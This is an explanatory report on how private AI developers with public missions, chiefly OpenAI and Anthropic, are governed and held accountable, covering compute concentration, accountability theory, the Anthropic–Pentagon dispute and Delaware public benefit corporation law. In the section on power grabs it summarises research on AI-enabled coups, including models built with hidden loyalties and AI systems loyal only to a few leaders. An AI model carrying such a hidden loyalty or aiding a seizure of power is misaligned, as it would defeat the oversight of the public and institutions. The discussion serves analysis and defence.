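# Private AI organisations that claim a public mission: governance and accountability

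## What these organisations are and what accountability means

A few private companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and some of them claim a public mission. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledges in its regulatory filings to pursue the long-term benefit of humanity through responsible development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the operating company. Both businesses are public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. Their competitors Google and Meta are ordinary companies.

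A mission-driven organisation is a private body that states a public purpose and says it will put that purpose above profit, or at least weigh the two against each other. This definition covers only what an organisation claims, and such claims are easy to make. Google's prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil" when the company went public in 2004, but the motto had no legal force, and critics have since accused Google of abandoning it, as ABC News recalls. How such a motto could be made binding is a question about accountability, and it becomes more pressing as fewer organisations hold the technology.

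### Who holds the strongest models

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Three companies make most of these models. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of what models can do, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Within three weeks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, compared with Gemini's 166 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

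Those are closed models, meaning that customers can use them only through the developer's own service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained numbers (the weights), so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking each major open model's score and looking back to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

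The size of the gap depends on the yardstick. Epoch AI, the research nonprofit that publishes the Capabilities Index, found an average lag of four months from the start of 2026. In cybersecurity, where the danger from a freely downloadable model is easiest to picture, the lag was six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. But Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed to an October ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that put Kimi ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which makes the gap look tiny. (Raschka used a different index from the same firm, one suited to comparisons over time, because the tests in the firm's main index change between versions.)

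All of these figures leave out models that developers have not released. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true lead could be longer than the public figures, and nobody outside the companies knows by how much. If the public figures are roughly right, though, one company's decision to withhold a model probably keeps that level of capability out of general circulation for months rather than permanently.

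Money explains much of the concentration. Training and running frontier models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips ("compute"). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five best-supplied developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are uncertain. DeepMind's figure could be anything from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it and OpenAI are about equally likely to have had the most.

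No charity could plausibly raise from donations what OpenAI and Anthropic spend on compute. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on it in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget. According to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

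OpenAI and Anthropic also own very little of the hardware they use, and rent the rest from a small group of companies. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI also found that Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon and from Google, which is one of its main competitors.

Compute matters a great deal, but a developer can evidently get close to the frontier without the largest share of it. OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and all five leading developers together probably used less than half, by Epoch AI's estimate. That leaves a lot of capacity outside the frontier labs, some of which a well-funded newcomer could in principle rent. The best open-weight model, Kimi, comes from China, although Chinese companies owned just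 over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Almost all figures for the computing power behind frontier AI are outsiders' estimates. Among the frontier developers, only OpenAI has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for training computation, and Our World in Data points out that many of these are the newest leading models. Unless a company chooses to disclose it, outsiders cannot be sure even how large its systems are.

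### Three parts of accountability

People use "accountability" loosely, for anything from good manners to good government. A much narrower definition, and a more useful one here, comes from Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union. Accountability in this sense is a relationship between an actor and a forum (a court, a regulator, a parliament, a board), and it has three parts:

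1. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum.
2. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement.
3. The actor may face consequences.

Scholars disagree about whether the third part is necessary, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens argues persuasively that the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from merely providing information. The forum need not punish anyone, as long as it could. Consequences can include a forced resignation or a veto over a decision, as well as fines. The forum may also leave enforcement to another body, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

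*An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later work, breaks the relationship into the same steps and quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen on the need for "building and applying capabilities" to sanction misconduct. These capabilities have to be built because a forum with legal power but no staff cannot impose sanctions in practice.

Several practices that companies describe as accountability do not meet this definition. Posting a safety report about a new model on the developer's website is transparency, which Bovens treats as only a precondition for accountability, since no particular forum has to examine the report. Asking outside experts for advice before a launch is consultation, since the company does not have to justify its decision to them afterwards and they can do nothing if it ignores them. All three parts of the definition would be present if a law obliged the developer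 to send the report to a regulator that could demand answers and impose a fine, although there would still be practical doubts about whether the regulator understood the report.

A self-imposed obligation can count as accountability, and Bovens gives voluntary audits as an example. This matters for AI because companies wrote many of their own rules. The weakness is that whoever imposed the obligation may be able to lift it.

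Each part of accountability is difficult for mission-driven AI companies. Explanation is limited because the law doesn't require them to publish very much, which makes it hard to know how well a company is governed, the tax-law scholar Ellen Aprill says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Judgement requires a standard, and "the benefit of humanity" is a poor one because it is harder to measure than profit. Experts who spoke to ABC News said that Anthropic's governance documents give the company wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society, which comes close to letting it set the standard by which it is judged. The consequences depend on who holds which legal rights, and those vary with the form of the organisation.

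### Why a limit on profit might earn trust

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann's 1980 article, *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, gave the leading explanation of why anyone would trust a mission-driven organisation. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, restate his theory and test it against what has happened in the decades since.

Markets discipline sellers when buyers can compare products, agree clear terms and check afterwards that they got what they paid for. Hansmann called it contract failure when buyers can't do this. Nursing-home residents, for example, are often too frail to judge their care or to complain about it, and the payer is often an insurer with less at stake. Hansmann's remedy is the nondistribution constraint, the rule that a nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it.

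A hypothetical nursing home charges $300 a day and spends $280 on care. Its managers could cut the spending to $240 without any resident noticing. In a for-profit home, the extra $40 a day can go to the owners, so they gain from every unnoticed cut. In a nonprofit home, nobody may take the $40 as profit. The managers might still waste it on nicer offices or their own salaries, so the motive to cheat is weaker but still present. Hansmann accepted that nonprofits may also run less efficiently, but he argued that for some services the reassurance they offer outweighs the lost efficiency. The mix of American hospitals is at least consistent with his argument, since only 1,214 out of 6,093 are for-profit.

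Hwang and Lund have since weakened the theory somewhat by listing nonprofit-controlled firms that make beer, furniture and car parts, products that buyers can judge perfectly well. They propose that a sincere purpose can partly replace shareholders by giving managers direction and motivating staff, and their opening example is Anthropic. This may well explain how a company can be run competently without shareholders in charge, but it gives much less reason to think that outsiders could correct the company if its staff were sincerely wrong about what is good for humanity.

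Hansmann's account fits AI quite well in one respect. Customers can compare models on price and on published tests of ability, but they have almost no way to check how carefully a developer looked for dangerous behaviour, or what it chose to leave out of its report. Because buyers cannot see safety, a developer that profits from skimping on it faces the same temptation as a nursing-home owner.

Contract failure is a problem between a seller and a buyer, so the theory fits AI developers poorly when the people harmed are not customers. If someone uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients are harmed even though they bought nothing from the developer. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and a seller can impose it while being completely honest with its customers, who may even prefer the more dangerous product. A limit on profit still helps a little, because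 it removes one reward for ignoring bystanders. It leaves other motives in place, including prestige, growth, winning a race, and the conviction that the world will be better off if this company wins. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University described that last motive to ABC News, speaking of a Silicon Valley bubble in which people "really think that what they’re doing is for the good of humanity".

The nondistribution constraint does not apply to the companies that build the models. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which may pay dividends to their shareholders. At OpenAI, the constraint applies to the nonprofit at the top, which owns 26% of the business. The public therefore gets the reassurance Hansmann described only indirectly, to the extent that the body at the top actually controls the company.

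### The forms compared

Six legal forms recur among organisations that claim a public purpose, in AI and elsewhere. One of them, the enterprise foundation, owns or controls a business, as the Carlsberg Foundation controls the Danish brewer Carlsberg. Another, the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), runs partly as software on a blockchain, and its members usually vote with tradable tokens. The last column of the table covers only lawsuits over the mission or the leaders' duties. Someone injured by a product may have an ordinary claim for damages whatever the organisation's legal form.

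| Form | Who chooses the leaders | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Usually the sitting board, which fills its own vacancies | In the United States, chiefly the state attorney general; a charity has no shareholders |
| PBC | Shareholders elect the directors | Shareholders; Delaware law sets a minimum holding for suits over the duty to balance interests |
| Company under a nonprofit (OpenAI) | The nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors | The attorney general, over the nonprofit's conduct; the company's shareholders, over its directors' conduct |
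| Company under a trust (Anthropic) | Trustees elect some or most directors; at Anthropic, four of seven | The company's shareholders; rights against the trustees depend on the trust's terms and on state law |
| Enterprise foundation (Carlsberg) | The foundation's self-renewing board, through its votes in the company | A public supervisor, where the law provides one; the company's other shareholders, over the company |
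| DAO | Token holders vote, usually in proportion to their tokens; there may be no directors | Often unclear; it depends on whether the members have registered a legal entity |

The forms overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic are each a PBC with another body above it, so two rows apply to each. Control can also be split within one company. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which lets them decide the three board seats that the trust does not fill.

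The same party seldom has both the right and the motive to sue. Shareholders have both in disputes about money, because bad management reduces their own returns, as Hwang and Lund explain. A shareholder in a PBC may also sue over a neglected public benefit, but usually has no financial reason to and often has a reason not to. Attorneys general are supposed to act for the public, but their offices generally lack the resources and incentives to watch nonprofits closely, according to Hwang and Lund. The mission's named beneficiaries (all of humanity, in Anthropic's case) have no general right to sue as beneficiaries under any of the six forms.

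## Whether well-meaning private control of advanced AI is acceptable

If humanity has no right to sue the companies that promise to serve it, a lot depends on the people who run them. Even if those people are sincere, careful and competent, it is unclear whether a private group should control advanced AI. The companies' founders thought it should, mostly because they expected the alternatives to be worse.

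### Why careful developers might belong at the frontier

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Very powerful AI is coming, whether or not any one company builds it.
2. A developer can influence how that goes only if it is at the frontier.
3. Some developers will be more careful than whoever would otherwise take their place.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, though it admits that almost everyone who has made such claims about their own work has been wrong, "often laughably so". It also says that the company's founders are not confident that AI will go well. OpenAI's 2018 Charter had already committed that company to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A frontier developer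 can test safety methods on the strongest models and refuse to sell to people who would do harm with them, and if it is successful enough, rivals may copy its rules.

Publishing a model's weights makes them available to everybody, which may appeal to people who dislike concentrated power. But nobody can recall published weights, and a moderately skilled user can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Attackers would also get the model on the same day as the hospitals and banks they want to attack, and defenders usually need time to fix the weaknesses that attackers could exploit with it. Withholding a model gives defenders a few months, which is valuable if they use the time.

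The weak point in the founders' argument is the assumption that a careful company will stay careful while racing. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the *Core views* essay, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak complains that the essay hardly discusses incentives. Founders, funders and employees all stand to gain from going faster, so a company that says it will resist should explain to readers how. He also asks why other labs would take any notice of the company's safety work. Each careful newcomer also adds a competitor to the race, which makes the first premise partly self-fulfilling.

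OpenAI's Charter had a good answer to the worry about racing. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI promised to stop competing and start helping. The Charter text in AGORA, a collection of AI governance documents, gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, so it would have judged for itself whether a rival was careful enough.

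OpenAI left the promise out of the new guiding principles it published in April 2026, according to an article carried by Index.vn. However, the campaign group Not For Private Gain lists the promise, along with the rest of the Charter, as having survived the company's 2025 restructuring. OpenAI's stated mission has also changed. In its 2016 filing, OpenAI said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", free of any need to generate a financial return. Neither the OpenAI Foundation's current mission nor the operating company's explicitly mentions safety, and the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that this will make it hard to hold their boards accountable for safety.

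The founders are right that if private companies are going to build frontier models anyway, the world is better off with careful ones among them. But this is only a reason to prefer careful companies to careless ones. It leaves open whether the public should accept private control of these models.

### Power that nobody can check

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if he never does. Pettit calls this domination. A slave with a kind master may go wherever she wants, but only while he stays kind. For Pettit, freedom is non-domination, which people achieve by having some control over the power they live under, for instance through laws they can contest.

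An AI developer could be in the master's position. Suppose a company's model runs the scheduling, billing and triage software in most of a country's hospitals, and the company can change overnight what the model will and won't do. Even if the company has never abused this power and its staff would be horrified at the idea, the hospitals still depend on its goodwill, and so do their patients, who have no contract with it.

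Seth Lazar, a philosopher who writes about power exercised through AI, argues that good results aren't enough to justify such power. He holds that the people who wield it must also have the proper authority and follow fair procedures, and that the public must be able to tell whether they do.

A defender of the companies can reply that customers, unlike slaves, are free to leave. This is a fair point where a competitor offers something nearly as good and switching is easy, but it doesn't help the patients. A defender can also reply that the objection would also rule out private power that societies tolerate. Drug companies, for example, make products on which people's lives depend. But a drug company has to satisfy a regulator before it sells anything, and it can't dismiss the regulator. Pettit's argument is therefore compatible with private ownership, but it counts against checks that the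 owner can remove.

A more practical objection, which doesn't depend on any theory of freedom, is that a well-meaning company can still be wrong about how dangerous its model is, and people who joined because they shared its outlook are badly placed to notice. Companies do have internal critics, and outside overseers may know less and move more slowly than the staff. But that is a reason to make overseers well informed rather than do without them, because without them an internal critic whom the leadership overrules has no one else to appeal to.

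### The danger of a power grab

Most of these worries assume that the people in charge stay within the law. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what happens if they don't. Even dictators currently need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their orders, so a coup can fail if enough people refuse. AI that outperformed top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence could do much of that work instead, so the plotters would need far fewer people to agree.

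The paper describes three ways this might happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a model, which an army or a ministry would then unknowingly install. Or a few officials or executives could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves and use them to gather power until they were strong enough to act.

The argument concerns systems more capable than today's, and it doesn't establish how likely anyone is to attempt a coup. A plotter would take a huge risk by trusting an AI system to carry one out, but that risk does little to protect everyone else. Executives who worry publicly about AI may be the least likely to try, but outsiders would struggle to tell a sincere executive from a patient plotter until quite late.

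Moving control to the government would not remove the danger. Davidson and colleagues think heads of state and military officials, as well as the leaders of AI projects, are among those most likely to plot to seize power. They instead recommend that developers audit models for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their strongest systems with several parties. They also want governments to oversee developers more closely and to buy critical AI from several independent suppliers. OpenAI at least endorses the goal, writing in 2026 that it did not want to see power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals".

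### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government put Anthropic's promise to refuse harmful uses to an expensive test. Judge Rita Lin recounts most of the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The company held a Top Secret facility clearance and had won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its military terms were looser than its commercial ones, allowing offensive cyber operations, for instance, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

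In autumn 2025 the Pentagon (which the administration calls the Department of War) asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on its use of Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet run autonomous weapons reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or he might instead treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

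Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The Pentagon then applied the supply chain label under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts.

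| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court (Judge Lin) | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Law behind the label | A 2010 law on the Pentagon's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin blocks the sanctions for the time being | 8 April: the court declines to suspend the label |
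| Main ruling | 27 August: the sanctions are unlawful | 25 September: the label is lawful, by 2 to 1 |

The appeals judges showed their leaning as early as April, when they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military supplies in wartime, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

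The courts disagreed most sharply about motive. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, which violates the First Amendment. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and the Pentagon had complained in a four-page risk memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The official who wrote the memo was also negotiating the contract. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, that official emailed Amodei that they were "very close". The appeals majority decided that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term that the department considered essential, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

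The judges also emphasised different facts about the technology. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The majority pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin discussed one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Both judges' points can be true, because a company that can't shut down a model after delivery can still train it beforehand to decline certain requests. Unexpected refusals seem like a good reason to test a model thoroughly or buy a different one, but they don't explain a ban on unrelated business between Anthropic and military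 contractors. The government conceded to Lin that no statute authorised that ban.

Critics of the appeals ruling focus on its reading of the 2018 law. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary to interpret key parts of the law, while Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

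As December approached, the label under the 2018 law still shut Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. Lin's order blocked the wider sanctions but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The episode is decent evidence that a mission-driven company will sometimes refuse a harmful use even when refusing hurts it. It is much weaker evidence that one company can set norms for the others. Hegseth had told Anthropic that plenty of other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. No outside body could have made Anthropic refuse, so a future chief executive could accept the terms that Amodei turned down.

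### Should a company be able to refuse an elected government?

The government's case is stronger than its conduct in the dispute might suggest. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but nobody elected Anthropic. If a supplier's terms determine which lawful operations the military can carry out, the supplier is making part of a decision that belongs to accountable officials. This is Pettit's objection again, with the company as the unchecked power. The appeals majority took much the same view, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

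Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes a narrower version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a supplier that the military relies on keeping control over lawful uses of its product. The most damaging evidence against Anthropic on this point is a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's negotiator, who said that company leaders expected the Pentagon to phone them in real time for an exception to either ban. Lin read this as an offer of flexibility, but it would put a company executive in the middle of a military decision, whereas a flat ban at least tells commanders in advance what they can't do.

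In Anthropic's defence, declining to sell something is different from stopping the government from acting. The Pentagon kept all its legal powers and had other suppliers. Winning an election entitles officials to make and carry out laws, but no law required Anthropic to sell Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Congress can debate and pass such a requirement, and courts can then review it.

The coup argument also gives some support to a right to refuse. Davidson and colleagues worry about a world in which officials no longer need the cooperation of people who might say no. If a supplier must allow any use an official calls lawful, officials face one fewer obstacle of that kind. Anthropic warned in its rehearing petition that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The docket in the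 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from Catholic theologians, employees of OpenAI and Google, and 149 former judges, and only one supporting the government, from Thayer.

Anthropic and the Pentagon may have differed little in practice. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was accurate, Anthropic's terms would have barely restricted the military, and the dispute was mostly about who gets to decide.

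A company should probably be free to turn down a government contract on terms it announces beforehand, and the government should be free to buy from another supplier. That depends on other suppliers being available. With only three companies making most frontier models, a refusal by all three would come close to setting military policy, and the case for letting a legislature overrule them would be much stronger.

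## The public benefit corporation: what the law requires

Anthropic says its stand against the Pentagon has cost it billions of dollars in business. Shareholders in an ordinary company might well ask what right the directors had to risk so much of their money. Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation (PBC) under Delaware law, which gives its directors a good legal defence. PBC status gives much less help to people who worry that the directors will do too little for the public.

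### The statute step by step

Delaware's corporation law sets out the special rules for PBCs in eight short sections, 361 to 368. Ordinary company law applies to everything else, so shareholders still elect the directors.

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter first requires the company's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. This can be almost any good effect, or reduction in a bad one, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders. The statute's examples include medical, environmental, literary and religious effects. It sets no minimum size for the effect, and no official has to approve the benefit.

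Directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the named benefit. The statute does not specify how much weight each should get. Suppose delaying a new model by three months would cost a company $2 billion and make a serious accident somewhat less likely. A board could balance these considerations and delay for three months, two weeks or not at all.

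Whichever choice the board makes, Section 365 treats the directors as having done their duty if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision. Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself count as a conflict, so a director who would lose $20 million from the delay can usually still vote on it.

A director who fails to balance the required interests will seldom have to pay damages. Delaware lets companies exempt their directors from damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to balance counts as neither unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise.

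At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement about the public benefit and the people the company affects. The statement must set out the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and the board's own assessment of how well the company did. A company's charter or bylaws can require it to publish the statement or get an outside certificate, but the law requires neither.

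Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and under section 367 they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they file. In a listed company, the minimum is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. For a company worth $100 billion, going public would therefore lower the minimum holding from $2 billion to $2 million.

The intended beneficiaries have no standing because, under section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. If criminals use a company's model to attack a hospital, the patients have no claim under this statute, even if the charter promises to benefit all of humanity. A patient could gain standing by buying stock, but she would need to hold $2 million of it, alone or together with other shareholders.

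### Getting in and getting out

In 2020, Delaware made it easier for an ordinary company to become a PBC. Amendments reduced the required shareholder vote from two-thirds to a simple majority and abolished appraisal rights for these conversions (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021, *The Future or Fancy?*). Under the original 2013 act, shareholders who objected could have a court set a fair price for their shares and make the company buy them out.

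The old rules probably deterred some listed companies from becoming public benefit corporations (PBCs). In 2017 the online marketplace Etsy gave up its certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that rates companies' social and environmental records, because keeping it would have meant converting to a PBC. Etsy called conversion "a complicated, and untested process". The software company Veeva Systems, which went public as an ordinary company in 2013, became a PBC in 2021, ABC News reports.

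It also became easier to turn a PBC back into an ordinary company, which shareholders can now do by amending the charter. The law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon ask what value the statute adds when shareholders can abandon it so freely.

A company can make it harder to give up PBC status by writing a higher voting threshold into its charter. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, checked the charters of all 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies that had not yet bought a business. Only four protected their PBC status this way, and none made it easier for shareholders to sue over the mission. Nine had shares with unequal voting rights, which usually keep founders in control and so protect the mission for as long as the founders care about it.

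Dammann suspects that inexperienced law firms are partly to blame for weak charters, since companies whose lawyers had handled PBC listings before tended to have stronger ones. He advises lawmakers to wait before tightening the rules. But 13 of the 15 companies that did not protect their PBC status required a supermajority to change other parts of their charters, so their lawyers evidently knew how to write such a clause.

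Elon Musk's AI company xAI has already given up its benefit corporation status, which it held under Nevada law rather than Delaware law. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, xAI incorporated as a benefit corporation in 2023, which required it to publish a yearly report on its impact on society. It dropped the status in May 2024, while Musk was in litigation with OpenAI. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites state records and a CNBC report, appeared only the following year, so for months people could have relied on a legal commitment to society that no longer existed.

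### A takeover bid under both sets of rules

A hypothetical AI developer's shares trade at $100. One bidder offers $160 a share in cash for the whole company, and the directors believe this bidder would disband the safety team. A second bidder, with a better safety record, offers $150.

If the developer is an ordinary company, its directors can reject both offers as long as they can argue that shareholders will do better in the long run if the company stays independent. Courts give boards wide discretion on this, but the argument gets harder to make as the price rises. If the directors decide to sell control, they lose most of that discretion. The *Revlon* rule, from a 1986 Delaware case, then requires them to seek the best price reasonably available. The first bidder therefore wins, assuming it can pay, and the directors can't accept $10 a share less out of concern for the safety team.

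Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press (in a story carried by ABC News) that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's offer to buy the company, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. He said this would have been true even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police the public square. He added that a public benefit charter is meant to avoid exactly this situation.

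If the developer is a PBC, its directors can accept the $150 bid because they think that bidder would be safer, or refuse both bids on safety grounds. They can also accept the $160 bid if they considered the safety team and decided that the extra money mattered more. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could likewise have weighed their doubts about Musk and still sold to him.

Even if the board refuses, the $160 bidder can ask the shareholders to elect directors who will accept, and investors who stand to gain 60% have a strong reason to agree. Some OpenAI employees apparently believed that becoming a PBC could protect a listed OpenAI from a hostile takeover, according to Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*. PBC status would give the directors a lawful reason to refuse a bid, but whoever elects the board could replace them with directors who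 would accept it.

### The first court ruling

The first decision on the duties of PBC directors came on 29 July 2026 (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). The case, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, was about MPower Financing, a PBC that provides student loans.

MPower was running short of cash and was about to break the terms of its existing debt. Two of its lenders, which already owned about a quarter of its stock, offered to lend it roughly $28 million, with the right to convert what MPower owed them into shares. Conversion would cut the other shareholders' stake from 74.5% to 15%, and those shareholders got no vote on the deal. Some of them sued the three directors who had approved it, alleging that the directors hadn't searched hard enough for a better offer.

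Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the suit. He concluded that PBC directors have no duty to get the highest price when they sell control, because such a duty would contradict the balancing requirement. He left open whether judges should still review these sales more closely than ordinary business decisions.

The suit failed because of the protection in section 365. According to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), the shareholders needed to allege facts suggesting that the directors had failed to inform themselves about all three interests, but their complaint dealt only with price. They argued late, and without detail, that the directors had done no balancing at all. To show that no sensible person would have approved the deal, they had to show that MPower got essentially nothing in return, but it plainly got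 money it needed.

A plaintiff who obtained the company's internal records before suing might get further. According to the law firm Akerman, the court repeatedly pointed out that these shareholders hadn't done so. Akerman also advises PBC boards to make sure their minutes show them balancing the three interests, but a court might struggle to tell whether such minutes reflect a serious discussion or just a lawyer's template.

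No Delaware court appears to have enforced the balancing duty against a board. In *Drakes Landing*, the duty protected directors from shareholders who wanted more money, and nobody sued on behalf of the students.

### Who invests and who reports

MPower was also among the 295 companies that Dorff and colleagues studied. They looked for every Delaware PBC that raised money from early-stage investors between 2013 and 2019, and found 707 funding rounds worth more than $2.5 billion in total. Most of the money seems to have come from conventional sources. Nine of the top ten investors, ranked by the total size of the rounds they joined, were ordinary profit-seeking firms, such as Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz.

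These investors did put smaller sums into PBCs, with a median round of $2 million compared with $2.9 million for the other companies they backed. The difference was slight in seed rounds but large in later-stage ones, where the median was $5 million for PBCs and $21 million for the others. Companies that sold to consumers made up a third of the PBCs but raised about half of the money, as one would expect if the label helps sell consumer products.

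It is hard to tell from this how investors regard the mission. They may think that doing good is profitable, that it costs little, or that nobody will enforce the duty. Dorff and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether companies use the form mainly for public relations. The sums are also small by the standards of frontier AI. Anthropic spent nearly four times as much on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026 as all of these companies raised in seven years.

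The evidence on reporting is older and shows poor compliance. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, Murray (2015) looked for the reports of 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. Only eight of the 100 that were still active had one. He had expected 30% to 60% to comply. One manager told him that her company hadn't written a report because it had no revenue yet, although the law makes no such exception.

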